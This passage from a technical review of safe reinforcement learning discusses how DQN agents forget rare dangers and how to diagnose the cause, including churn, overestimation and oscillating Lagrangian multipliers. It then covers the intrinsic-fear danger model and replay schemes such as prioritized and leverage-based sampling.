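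Because Q-learning passes on overestimates, a DQN agent's values can inflate and its policy can get worse even while its buffer contains plenty of failures. An experimenter can check for this by running the agent from saved states and comparing the return it collects with the return its Q-function predicted. General overestimation makes predictions too high even in ordinary states, while forgetting should mainly make predictions less accurate for states that have become rare in the data. The two can also occur together, because forgetting a danger can itself cause overestimates.

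Another possible cause is how fast these policies change. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in a typical DQN agent on Atari, the highest-valued action changes in a large fraction of states within a few updates. They removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and judged that the most likely cause of these changes was deep learning with noisy updates. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the batch it was just trained on.

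By that definition, an agent forgets a danger when many small steps of churn add up in one direction. In the earlier example, braking behind a truck scored 0.3 higher than keeping speed. Churn alone would move that margin up and down around 0.3, occasionally pushing it below zero for a few updates. Forgetting would shrink the average margin for as long as the agent met no trucks. Failures should therefore become more likely with time since the last crash if the agent is forgetting, but stay about equally likely if churn alone causes them.

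Schaul and colleagues also suggest that churn is a hidden form of exploration and that the random actions in an ε-greedy policy matter less than researchers had assumed. To test for exploration noise, the experimenter therefore has to freeze the agent's weights as well as set ε to zero. If the agent is still learning, its preferred action keeps changing, so it continues to try new actions.

### A safety multiplier that overshoots

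Constrained reinforcement learning handles safety separately from reward. The agent incurs a cost for each unsafe event, and the designer sets a limit *d* on the total. A common family of algorithms, called Lagrangian methods, subtracts the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight λ, the multiplier. The algorithm then adjusts λ during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + K (J − d)),

where J is the current policy's cost and K sets how quickly λ responds.

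Suppose the limit is 25, K is 0.01 and the policy's cost is 45. The next update raises λ by 0.2. If the cost then falls to 35, λ rises by another 0.1. When the cost reaches 25, λ stops rising, but it is now at its highest, so the policy keeps becoming more cautious and its cost falls well below the limit. λ starts to fall only once the cost is below 25, and it keeps falling until the cost is back above 25. Safe and unsafe periods alternate even though the agent has forgotten nothing.

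In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried, where simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. In their example, λ lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost, which is typical of a controller that reacts only to accumulated error. Raising K made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but very high values reduced the reward. Adding a term proportional to the current violation damped most of the swings and kept the reward high over a wide range of K.

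These results suggest several ways to tell the causes apart. The timing of a multiplier's swings depends on K, while the timing of forgetting should depend on how long old experience stays in the data. Holding λ constant stops cycles caused by the multiplier but not those caused by forgetting. An experimenter can also inspect the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. If it still predicts high costs in dangerous states that the policy is entering, a low λ explains the failure better than forgetting does. In the experiments of Stooke and colleagues, the limits allowed some cost in every episode, so unsafe events never disappeared from the data, and forgetting is an unlikely cause of the swings they saw.

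Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that both the classical multiplier and the version with the added terms still oscillate because they react late and depend on careful tuning. Their controller estimates and cancels disturbances during training, and gradually tightens the limit. They report up to 74% fewer violations. Because they changed only the controller, forgetting can't have caused most of the violations this removed.

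*LOCU* (2026) found that, with several constraints at once, the improved controller kept costs fairly stable only in a narrow range of settings. Some methods use a network to give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes oscillation worse, partly because the network can wrongly extend high penalties to safe states near hazards. Other algorithms, such as CRPO, have no multiplier and switch between updates that only raise reward and updates that only cut cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes CRPO as prone to oscillate between the two.

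If the limit is zero, the simple multiplier rule can't produce this cycle, because costs are never negative and so λ can never fall. But λ may rise far too high, as Peng and Billard (2024) found in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* when they reran the code of an earlier paper. That paper had compared two ways of learning which states are forbidden and judged one inferior because its agents performed worse. Peng and Billard inspected what the two methods had learned and found it equally accurate, so the agents' performance had misled the earlier researchers about what the networks contained. The supposedly inferior method assigned some cost even to states that the expert visited, and with a limit of zero, λ kept growing and held the reward down. When Peng and Billard raised the threshold for calling a state forbidden, λ levelled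 off and the reward recovered.

### Catching the loss as it happens

Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, detected a lost skill by testing agents from a starting point never used in training. The agents crossed an obstacle course on a grid. They lost a point for hitting spikes or lava, lava also ended the episode, and locked doors needed keys of the right colour. The layout details changed in every episode, but the order of the rooms stayed the same. Training always started from the top left corner. Every 20 epochs, the researchers started each of 30 independently trained agents from a nearby square and counted how many reached the goal.

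The agents used double DQN, a variant of DQN designed to reduce overestimation of action values. Some sampled uniformly from their replay buffers, and others favoured transitions with large TD errors. Both groups learned early in training to complete the course, then lost the skill as training continued. Agents that also trained on a protected store of encounters with spikes and other key events kept improving.

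Kompella and colleagues suspect that the buffers filled with routes that started in the usual corner and avoided the spikes, and that the Q-function overfitted to these routes and lost its estimates for nearby moves. The success of the protected store supports this explanation, but the store also supplied extra examples of other events, such as picking up keys and opening doors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spike examples. With one test episode per agent, chance alone moves the count by two or three out of 30, so the evidence is the sustained decline rather than any single count.

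Training performance would not have revealed this loss, because the agents almost never faced the shifted start during training. For the same reason, their test failures did not enter the training data and prompt relearning, as the driving agent's crashes do. The experiment therefore shows forgetting but not the repeated failures in training that can follow. The researchers acknowledge that few people would expect an agent to handle a shifted start in such a small task, but they consider forgetting a serious problem in larger settings, such as a racing simulator where a car rarely leaves the track.

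Peng and Billard show the decay and the relapse in order. In their work, a network learns a map of forbidden states from expert demonstrations. If the policy earns more reward than the expert by going where the expert never goes, training marks those places as probably forbidden. The policy then trains to respect the new map, and the two steps alternate. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a target by passing to the right of an obstacle. The researchers plotted the map at four stages of training for an earlier method, MECL, which learns only from the latest trajectories:

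- At iteration 18, the map covered most of the forbidden area.
- By iteration 26, the policy moved almost exactly like the expert, and part of the forbidden area had vanished from the map.
- By iteration 30, the policy had shifted left into an area that was forbidden all along.

They call this "constraint forgetting". The map got worse before the violation, as we would expect if forgetting were the cause, and the policy then followed the faulty map. But a lack of forbidden states to train on was only part of the cause. When the policy and the expert visit the same states, training marks them as both suspicious and allowed, and the conflicting updates push the network in nearly random directions.

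The plots come from one method on one task, but Peng and Billard also ran a controlled comparison. Their own method keeps examples of forbidden states from earlier iterations, and they trained it five times with this memory and five times without. Without the memory, the accuracy of the map in the obstacle task oscillated constantly after two million steps. The memory made little difference in a task where the forbidden area was everything beyond a straight wall. This is good evidence that losing the examples mattered, at least when the boundary was complicated.

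### A collapse with several possible causes

Many reports of forgetting lack such a comparison. In a longer experiment, Renna trained DQN and PPO on the object-pushing task for nine million steps. DQN succeeded in 58% of test episodes after four million steps, but in only 1% by the end of training. The thesis attributes this collapse to catastrophic forgetting. According to this explanation, the Q-function began to overestimate every action once the replay buffer, which held a million transitions, had discarded the early failures.

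That may be right, but the thesis measures neither the number of failures left in the buffer nor the accuracy of the values. The buffer began to discard old data after one million steps, about three million steps before the collapse. The task also changed over that time, because each success widened the range of starting positions. PPO, which keeps no old data, ended with a success rate of 73%. PPO differs from DQN in many other ways, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but a shortage of old data alone should hurt PPO too.

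### A minimal diagnostic protocol

An experimenter who saves copies of the network at regular intervals, called checkpoints, can test for forgetting with four checks. They consist of freezing the weights, making the frozen policy greedy so that it always takes its preferred action, probing its values on danger states kept out of training, and restoring the lost data. The explanations predict different results:

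| Cause | Frozen weights | Frozen and greedy | Values on held-out danger states | Lost data restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Checkpoints from safe periods stay safe, apart from random slips | Those checkpoints stop failing | Correct at first, then drift | Failures fall |
| Exploration noise | Failures continue | Failures stop | Stay correct | Little change |
| Overestimated values | Failures vary with the checkpoint | Same | Too high, as in ordinary states | Limited improvement |
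| Rapid policy change | Failures differ between neighbouring checkpoints | Same | Fluctuate around a steady average | Little change |
| Oscillating multiplier | Failures depend on λ before the freeze | Same | Predicted costs stay correct | Swings continue |
| Reward for failing | Failures continue | Failures continue | Correctly favour failing | Failures continue |

The frozen tests should cover several checkpoints, including some from safe periods and some from just before a failure. They also need many episodes. If an agent completes *n* episodes without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 0.003, the failure rate of the frozen Pong agent that sampled its actions, therefore takes about 1,000 episodes without a failure.

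The experimenter should collect the danger states for the probe early in training, while failures are common. At each checkpoint, the probe measures how much higher the agent values the safe action than the dangerous one, or the policy's probability of taking the dangerous action. If the safe action never had the higher value, the agent never learned the danger and can't have forgotten it. Testing a second set of ordinary states shows whether any error is general.

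To test whether restoring old danger data prevents the failures, the experimenter continues training from one checkpoint in three runs. One proceeds as before, another adds the old danger transitions, and a third adds the same number of old ordinary transitions. The third run is needed because the pendulum experiments showed that more varied data can steady an agent whether or not the data is old. If only the run with danger transitions stays safe, the shortage of dangerous experience caused the failures. For a method without a buffer, such as PPO, the experimenter can start some episodes in danger states instead.

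## Intrinsic fear: a separate model that predicts danger

Lipton and colleagues proposed intrinsic fear, a remedy for agents that forget dangers once those dangers drop out of their data. The agent keeps its knowledge of dangers in a second network, trained on data that is never discarded. This network predicts how likely a catastrophe is within the next few moves, and the agent subtracts a multiple of that prediction from the value of entering a state.

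The name plays on intrinsic motivation, a family of methods that give an agent extra reward for discovering new states, whereas intrinsic fear penalizes the agent for rediscovering catastrophic ones. In *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, an early version of the paper, Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016) compare the method to a parent who scolds a child for running around with a knife, so that the child can learn to stop without stabbing anyone.

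### One turn of the algorithm

The agent has two networks. One is an ordinary DQN, which estimates the Q-function. The other is the danger model, F, which has the same architecture except for its output. F takes a state and estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within *k* moves. Lipton and colleagues call *k* the fear radius.

Besides the usual replay buffer, the agent keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer, which hold states rather than whole transitions. Each turn has four steps:

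1. The agent chooses an action by the ε-greedy rule and adds the transition to the replay buffer.
2. If the action led to a catastrophe, the agent copies the last *k* states of the episode into the danger buffer and the earlier ones into the safe buffer.
3. It draws a random batch from the replay buffer and updates the Q-network towards a target that includes the danger model's prediction.
4. It draws another batch, half from the danger buffer and half from the safe buffer, and trains the danger model to output 1 for the dangerous states and 0 for the safe ones.

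With a radius of 5, if a car crashes on turn 60, the algorithm adds its last five states to the danger buffer and its first 55 to the safe buffer. If the car crashes on turn 4, all its states count as dangerous. The algorithm needs only a catastrophe detector, a function that recognizes a catastrophic state once the agent has reached it, so nobody has to describe in advance what danger looks like.

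The paper's text and pseudocode differ on when the agent adds states to the safe buffer. In the text, an episode contributes safe states only if it ends in a catastrophe, while in the pseudocode the agent adds safe states on every uneventful turn. Under the text's rule, an agent that stops having catastrophes also stops adding to either buffer, so its danger model keeps training on a fixed set of old states.

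The update target in step 3 is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where λ is the fear factor, which sets the size of the penalty. If *s′* is a catastrophe that ends the episode, the target is *r* − λ.

Lipton and colleagues print this target without the discount factor γ, which their ordinary Q-learning target includes. The omission is probably a mistake, because without discounting, the value for an agent that survives indefinitely and keeps earning reward would grow without limit. The examples below include γ.

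The fear factor increases linearly from zero to its full size over a set number of turns, because Lipton and colleagues found that this made training more stable. On Cart-Pole, the increase takes a million turns. The paper's pseudocode applies it only to targets that end in a catastrophe, although the text describes it as general.

In the earlier example of the car behind the truck, the car's estimate is 5.0 for keeping speed and 3.8 for braking, and the ordinary target for keeping speed is 4.6. If the danger model gives the next state a score of 0.3 and λ is 10, the penalty is 3 and the target becomes 1.6. After five such updates at a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for keeping speed is 3.6, which is below the 3.8 for braking, so the car has learned to brake without hitting the truck.

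### Why the danger model can remember

The danger model is a neural network with shared weights, so it could forget as the Q-network does, but it remembers because it keeps training on old dangerous states. Suppose the car has crashed 100 times and the fear radius is 5, so the danger buffer holds 500 states. If the danger model trains on 32 states per turn, 16 of them come from that buffer. Over a million turns, the model sees each dangerous state about 32,000 times, however well the car now drives. DQN replays a crash from its ordinary buffer eight times before the crash is deleted.

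Lipton and colleagues note that the agent can store every dangerous state because catastrophes are rare. The danger model's labels also stay fixed, whereas the Q-network's targets change with its own estimates. However, according to the early version of the paper, the danger model protects the agent only as long as it is not itself susceptible to catastrophic forgetting.

The Q-network has no such protection, so its estimates can still drift and the car may start to edge closer to trucks. But every step into the danger zone now carries a penalty from the danger model, so a near miss can correct the drift. On this interpretation, the agent may keep forgetting and relearning, but it turns back at the edge of the danger zone instead of crashing, provided the zone is wide enough to allow this.

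The half-and-half batches make danger as common as safety in training, so the model tends to overstate the true chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a state makes up 10 of 500 entries in the danger buffer and 20,000 of a million entries in the safe buffer. It accounts for 2% of each, so a well-trained model gives it a score of 0.5, even though a catastrophe followed only about one visit in 2,000. The score is better understood as a measure of how much a state resembles the run-up to past catastrophes.

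### What the two theorems guarantee

Adding a penalty changes what the agent maximizes, which could make it worse at its task. Lipton and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds this loss, assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the best policy for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. The best policy for the penalized task then earns at most λε less than that policy on the original task, measured by average reward per turn or by the discounted equivalent on the same scale.

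The danger model's output is at most 1, so the penalty is at most λ per turn. The original best policy incurs it on at most a share ε of its turns, so its average score with the penalties is at least its old average minus λε. The policy that is best under the penalties must do at least as well. Removing the penalties cannot lower its score, so its average without them is also at least the original best average minus λε.

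The argument assumes that the danger model outputs zero outside the danger zone, and it compares the best possible policies, whether or not an agent would find them. The early version of the paper assumed that the optimal policy never enters danger states, in which case ε is zero and the penalty causes no loss. The later version assumes only that the optimal policy rarely enters them, so the penalty may cause some loss.

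The loss allowed by the theorem depends heavily on the fear factor, λ. Lipton and colleagues set λ to 40 in Adventure Seeker. If the best policy spends 1% of its time in danger states (ε = 0.01), the allowed loss is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent that could have earned 0.9 might earn 0.5. Once ε exceeds 0.025, the allowed loss is greater than 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. For Atari games they set λ to 0.5, so an ε of 1% allows a loss of only 0.005, provided the rewards stay between 0 and 1.

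Theorem 2 covers a danger model that makes mistakes because it learned from a limited number of samples. The expected loss from those mistakes shrinks as the number of samples grows. It rises with the fear factor and with the flexibility of the model family, since a more flexible family needs more data to fit accurately.

The theorem also lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the true one, which makes it less sensitive to errors in the danger model but adds a loss from short-sightedness. That loss can outweigh the benefit. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the part of the bound due to classification errors to a fifth, but the part due to short-sightedness becomes 0.8, again on a scale from 0 to 1 and ignoring constant factors. Bounds of this type also normally assume independent samples from one fixed distribution, but the danger buffer holds runs of consecutive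 states that a changing policy collected.

Both theorems limit how much the penalty can reduce the agent's return. Neither shows that the method stops forgetting, because forgetting happens during training and the theorems compare policies that are already optimal. The evidence that the method stops forgetting therefore has to come from its experiments.

### The best place to stand is at the edge of danger

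Lipton and colleagues assume that a good policy seldom enters danger states, but this assumption fits poorly with their own toy game, Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest next to the drop. The best threshold policy steps left above about 0.95 and right below it. With moves of 0.01 and a fear radius of 5, the danger zone also begins near 0.95, so the player spends about half its time there. That makes ε about 0.5, which is too high to count as rare. At that value, the theorem allows a loss of 20, although no policy can lose more than 1.

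The actual loss is small because the player can stand a little lower. With a threshold of 0.90, random noise would carry it above 0.95 on roughly one turn in 6,000. The penalties would then reduce its reward by less than 0.01 per turn, and the lower position would reduce it by about 0.05. The proof of Theorem 1 works for any comparison policy, not only the best one, so with a perfect danger model, the policy that is best under the penalties must earn at least what this cautious player earns minus that 0.01. The loss is at most about 0.06 per turn, ignoring the initial climb.

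Standing lower also makes the player far safer than it would be under the best policy for the original reward. By the same rough estimate, a player with its threshold at 0.95 falls about once in several thousand turns, and one with its threshold at 0.90 falls less than once in 100 million turns. An agent with intrinsic fear could therefore stop falling partly because the penalty made it more cautious, and not only because the danger model helped it remember.

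### Results on the toy problems

On the toy problems, Lipton and colleagues compared a DQN that had a danger model to an otherwise identical DQN without one. Both used networks with a single hidden layer of 128 units.

In Adventure Seeker the radius was 5, because a player can escape from danger with only a few steps' notice. The fear factor reached its full value of 40 within 1,000 moves. Every agent with a danger model stopped falling within 14 runs (presumably episodes). After that its reward per episode had no upper limit, because the episode never ended. The plain DQN kept falling at a constant rate.

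Some colleagues had suspected that the plain agent failed because of off-policy learning, in which an agent learns the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. To test this, the researchers trained a variant called expected SARSA on both toy problems. Its update target uses the average value of the next actions, weighted by how likely the current policy is to choose each one, instead of the maximum. They report that this did not solve the problem. The result makes it less likely that the main cause is the maximum in the Q-learning target, which passes on overestimates. But expected SARSA still builds its targets from its own estimates, so the result doesn't rule out every kind of instability in the values.

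The researchers settled on a fear radius of 20 for Cart-Pole, the pole-balancing task, after only some of the agents did well with a shorter one. In the unsuccessful runs, the danger model's output rose above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a failure, when the agent could no longer save the pole. In the more successful runs, the model often produced scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual warning gave the Q-network a richer signal.

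A falling pole has momentum, so the agent may have needed to push ten moves before the drop to save it. A penalty on only the last five moves makes no distinction between the choices that matter, because the agent will reach the penalized state whatever it does. Lipton and colleagues found that the danger model generally worked best with a wider radius than prior knowledge would suggest.

Following this advice weakens the guarantee in Theorem 1. A wider radius turns more states into danger states, so a good policy spends more of its time in them and ε rises. A wide radius also mislabels ordinary states. An untrained agent usually drops the pole after a couple of dozen moves, so with a radius of 20 the danger buffer at first holds almost every state the agent has seen, including the upright pole at the start. Phasing in the fear factor slowly probably helps, because the agent can collect longer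 episodes before the danger model's mistakes have much effect.

### Results on three Atari games

Lipton and colleagues then tested the method on Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with a danger model earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three games, but the reasons seem to differ between games.

The agents also suffered fewer catastrophes in Asteroids, where a ship shoots at rocks and must avoid colliding with them. Of the Atari results, this one best fits the method's purpose.

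In Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player shoots fish and surfaces for oxygen, the agents with a danger model scored higher than the plain DQN but ended up with about the same catastrophe rate. They had fewer catastrophes early on, then moved to a style of play that accepted more of them for a higher score. The researchers say that this interplay between the reward and the danger penalty needs further study. The small fear factor may be part of the explanation. If shooting a fish earns a reward of 1, as it does with DQN's clipped rewards, then entering a state with a danger score of 0.5 reduces the reward by only 0.25, so the agent may have good reason to take the risk.

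In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road through traffic and scores only when it reaches the other side. Over the experiment's few thousand episodes, the plain DQN never scored, while the agent with a danger model improved rapidly. Because the plain DQN never crossed the road, forgetting can't explain its failure. The danger model helped here by giving useful feedback in a game with very little reward.

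Faster learning also makes the other results harder to interpret. A danger model gives the agent extra information about which states are bad from early in training, and Lipton and colleagues present faster learning as a bonus of the method. An agent could therefore fail less often because it learned a better policy sooner, because the penalty made it more cautious, or because the danger model preserved information about old dangers. Comparing agents with and without the model does not separate these explanations. Training the danger model on a buffer that discards its oldest states would help test the memory explanation. If that explanation is right, the agent should relapse once the old failures are gone from the buffer, while an agent with a permanent danger buffer should not.

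### Replaying catastrophes more often did not help

Lipton and colleagues also tried simpler, memory-based methods that left the reward alone and trained the Q-network on failures more often. These methods did not improve on the plain DQN, and the researchers concluded that the notion of a danger zone seems to be necessary.

A plausible explanation for this conclusion is that the transition ending in a crash records only the last moment before impact, when braking no longer helps. Replaying it a thousand more times teaches the Q-network that this moment is bad, but the agent has to learn that it should have braked five moves earlier. Q-learning passes this information back one step at a time, because each state takes its target from the next one, so the buffer must also contain the transitions that lead up to the crash. If those are gone, the low value at the end cannot reach the decision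 that mattered. The danger model doesn't need this step-by-step process because it labels all the states in the run-up at once.

The null result is weak evidence against oversampling in general. Lipton and colleagues mention it only in passing and don't report the sampling rates or how long their memory kept the failures. If the buffer still evicted failures, drawing them more often would help only until the last one was evicted. Protecting the whole run-up to each failure would also be a different experiment. The obstacle-course agents of Kompella and colleagues kept their skill when they trained on a protected store of key events.

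### Objections to the method

The designer must be able to recognize a catastrophe. This is easy for a fall or a collision, but harder for damage that builds up slowly or goes unnoticed at the time. When a catastrophe is missed, the states leading up to it are labeled safe, which trains the danger model to underestimate the danger. The Atari experiments make the opposite mistake by treating a lost life as a catastrophe, though even good players lose lives in these games.

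A more serious limitation is that the agent has to fail before the fear model can learn to predict danger, so the method does little to prevent the first catastrophe of each kind. The danger buffer starts empty, and even the best agents on Cart-Pole failed a few hundred times. That many failures is acceptable in a simulator but not for a car on a public road.

One way around this is to take the warning signal from people. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a reward function on measurements of people's pulse, which reflect the body's fight-or-flight response. People grow nervous near a cliff edge or on a fast bend before anything has gone wrong, so this signal could warn an agent about dangers it has never experienced. But it would reflect what frightens people, which isn't always what is dangerous to the agent.

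A danger model can also become outdated, because its labels record what happened under the policy in use at the time. A beginner who drifts close to a truck may crash from a position that a skilled driver could escape, but the danger buffer keeps that position labelled as dangerous forever. As the policy improves, it also reaches situations that neither buffer contains, where the model's output is little better than a guess. If the model underestimates the danger, the agent may run into a new catastrophe, which then enters the buffer. If it overestimates the danger, the agent stays away and never gathers the evidence that would correct the estimate.

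A fear factor large enough to deter one catastrophe can make a catastrophe attractive if the danger model raises false alarms, which is worse than making the agent miss rewards. In Adventure Seeker, suppose a player stays where it earns 0.9 per turn, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a fear factor of 40. If the danger model wrongly gives every state a score of 0.05, the penalty is 2 per turn, so the player's net reward is −1.1 per turn and its return is −110. Falling off the hill brings a single penalty of about 40, so the player would do better to jump. The break-even false score is only about 3%, and the half-and-half training batches push scores upwards.

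Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only problems where some states are closer to catastrophe than others. If a single action could cause a catastrophe from any state, the danger model would have no sequence of increasingly dangerous states to learn from, and they expect that the method might fail.

The experiments, which date from 2016 to 2018, are also small. They cover two toy problems and three Atari games, with plain DQN as the baseline. Later changes to DQN, such as double DQN and better ways to sample the replay buffer, might shrink the gap or leave it unchanged. No independent group appears to have published an attempt to replicate intrinsic fear, although one may exist in less visible work. The evidence that agents forget catastrophes is broader, because *Trial without Error* independently reports this in an A3C agent on Pong, but it did not test a learned danger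 penalty.

### Fear from 38 stored examples

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty similar to that of Lipton and colleagues, but its method does not require the agent to fail first. The method was inspired by how young animals learn fear from their parents. The paper does not cite Lipton and colleagues, so the two methods seem to have been invented separately.

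The test environment is Sidewalk, a three-dimensional simulation in which an agent has to reach a goal without walking into the road. The agent sees only what is in front of it and earns a reward only for reaching the goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode but brings no penalty, so the agent gets no direct feedback that the road is bad.

The researchers prepared 38 examples of danger and 38 counterexamples in advance. Each is a sequence of three steps, towards the road in the danger examples and in any other direction in the counterexamples. They trained a network with an external memory to tell the two apart. While the agent later explores, this network encodes the agent's last three views and compares the result with the codes in memory. The closer the match with the danger examples, the higher the danger score. If the score passes a set threshold, the agent receives a negative reward.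 The sequences matter because a single image can show that a road is nearby but not that the agent is walking towards it.

The agent trained with PPO for 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps. Sanchez and colleagues compared three thresholds with plain PPO and with an earlier method, by three of the same researchers, that matches single images. They averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Average episode length | Average task reward | Highest task reward |
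|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 115 ± 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Single images | 61 ± 19 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 ± 9 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 ± 11 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 ± 7 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

With the middle threshold, the agent survived about 18% longer than with PPO alone. With the highest threshold, which punishes only close matches, it survived for less time than with PPO alone but reached the goal more often than with the other settings. None of the agents came close to solving the task. They averaged 0.001 at best, while a method that starts from a known optimal policy earns about 0.77. The longer episodes suggest that the agents learned to stay out of the road, but not that they learned to do anything else useful.

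The single-image version shows the false-alarm problem on a small scale. It gave the agent a slight negative reward all the time, in effect penalizing it for staying alive, and its episodes were about half as long as those of PPO alone. Sanchez and colleagues explain that ending the episode had become the agent's best choice. They also found that setting the threshold too low makes the agent avoid too much, which they liken to generalized anxiety disorder. They advise against using the method in critical infrastructure because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risks.

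The design has one clear advantage for an agent that forgets. The researchers trained the memory before the agent began to learn, so nothing the agent does later can evict the examples or alter the network that processes them. However, the memory can't learn a danger that nobody put into it. PPO still trains the policy only on fresh rollouts, so the policy could drift back towards the road, and the memory would then penalize it again. The study did not test whether this happens. Its agents trained for 1,000 episodes, which allowed at most about 330 updates at one every 450 steps, and they had hardly learned a skill they could lose.

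## Choosing which past experiences to keep and replay

Intrinsic fear adds a second network and leaves the Q-network's replay buffer unchanged. A designer can instead change the buffer so that the Q-network itself keeps training on old dangers. The buffer has a retention rule, which determines which transition to evict when the buffer is full, and a separate sampling rule, which determines which stored transitions go into each training batch. DQN evicts the oldest transition and samples uniformly.

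De Bruin and colleagues point out that a good sampling rule picks the transitions that can teach the agent most now, while a good retention rule keeps the ones it will need later. An agent that samples badly can make up for it in the next batch, but it can never recover a transition it has evicted.

### Prioritized replay: sampling by surprise

The best-known alternative to uniform sampling is the prioritized replay of Schaul and colleagues. It changes only the sampling rule, and the buffer still holds the most recent million transitions. The method assumes that the agent has most to learn from transitions with large TD errors. Each transition *i* has a priority pᵢ, and the agent draws it with probability

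P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α,

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. The exponent α sets the strength of the preference, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. In one version, the priority is the size of the transition's last TD error plus a small constant, so that every transition keeps some chance of replay. In the other, it is 1 divided by the transition's rank when the buffer is sorted by error. The researchers settled on an α of 0.6 for the first version and 0.7 for the second. New transitions enter with the highest priority so that the agent replays them soon.

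With the rank-based version, DQN's median score on 49 Atari games rose from 48% to 106%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. A small test on images suggests that the method can also help with rare data. After the researchers removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits, prioritized sampling came close to the accuracy of a network trained with 100 times more weight on those digits. Errors on rare examples shrink more slowly, so the method keeps sampling them.

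Once the agent has learned a danger, it replays that danger less often than a typical transition. Suppose a new crash has a TD error of 1 and a typical transition has an error of 0.01. With α at 0.6, the agent draws the crash about 16 times as often. After the Q-function has learned the crash, its error may fall to 0.001, and the agent then draws it only a quarter as often as a typical transition. Such a low error is plausible because the target for a crash that ends the episode is a fixed penalty, while most other targets keep changing. At that rate, the agent would replay the crash about twice before evicting it, compared with eight times under uniform sampling.

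The priority can also be out of date, because the agent recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. If the Q-function drifts and the crash's error grows again, its stored priority stays low until the next draw. For a crash replayed twice in 250,000 updates, the next draw is about 125,000 updates away on average, which is longer than the 300 to 90,000 updates in which the car's preference for braking could disappear in the earlier example of drift.

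When the crash is finally replayed, its priority jumps and the agent relearns the danger quickly. Prioritized replay can therefore repair some forgetting, but only while the crash is still in the buffer. Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus that raises a transition's priority the longer it goes without replay, which would shorten the wait. They also discuss using priorities to decide which transitions to erase. Because an erased transition can't be replayed later, they suggest preserving enough old experience "to prevent cycles". In the obstacle-course experiment described earlier, agents with prioritized replay lost their skill just as those with uniform sampling did.

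Prioritized sampling also favors transitions with noisy outcomes, because they always have some TD error, however well the agent has learned the average. When de Bruin and colleagues added noise to the sensors and motors in two simulated control tasks, prioritized sampling drew the noisier transitions more often and performed consistently worse than uniform sampling. Replaying noise that the agent can never learn would leave less replay for dangers it has already learned.

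### Sampling by how unusual a transition looks

A score that doesn't depend on the Q-function avoids some of these problems. Saxena and Scheinker score each transition by its statistical leverage, a measure of how far it lies from the bulk of the stored data. Their simplest version picks the state variable whose distribution has the heaviest tails, measures how many standard deviations each transition's value is from the average, and squares that number. A value five standard deviations from the average scores 25, and a value 0.5 standard deviations away scores 0.25. Each batch mixes uniform draws with draws in proportion to the score. A danger that looks unusual keeps its high score after the agent has learned it.

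They tested the method on the two-room grid described earlier, in which only 5% of 40,000 logged transitions came from the annex and its corridor. The figures below are the share of starting points in that rare region from which the agent reached the goal, averaged over 20 runs:

| Sampling rule | Success from the rare region |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 88.2% |
| Prioritized by TD error | 88.8% |
| Half uniform, half by leverage | 94.1% |
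| One quarter uniform, three quarters spread evenly over the top tenth of scores | 98.9% |
| Half from each region, using labels | 98.7% |

The method can only favour dangers that look different from ordinary experience. Saxena and Scheinker calculate that if a rare group lies five standard deviations from the common one, a half-and-half mixture draws it at most 13.5 times as often as uniform sampling would, however rare it is. Experiences of black ice that looks like wet road would be drawn almost no more often than under uniform sampling.

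In a test with a simulated robot arm, the rare task was to push a disk around an obstacle, and no single state variable identified it. Scoring individual transitions gave success rates of 38% to 51%, compared with 49% for uniform sampling. Scoring stretches of 24 transitions by the disk's position relative to its goal raised the rate to 69%, not far below the 74% that the researchers achieved with labels. The designer therefore has to know roughly what makes the rare case unusual.

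Both tests used fixed logs of experience, so nothing left the buffer and the agent gathered no new data. Neither test therefore shows whether the method prevents forgetting during ordinary training. Both also measured success at rare tasks and did not count safety failures.

### Reservoirs: a fair sample of the whole past

Evicting the transitions with the smallest errors, the obvious way to extend prioritized replay to retention, is a poor rule for remembering dangers because it discards the transitions the agent has learned best. De Bruin and colleagues note that if the Q-function later gets worse around those transitions, the agent cannot recover the discarded samples.

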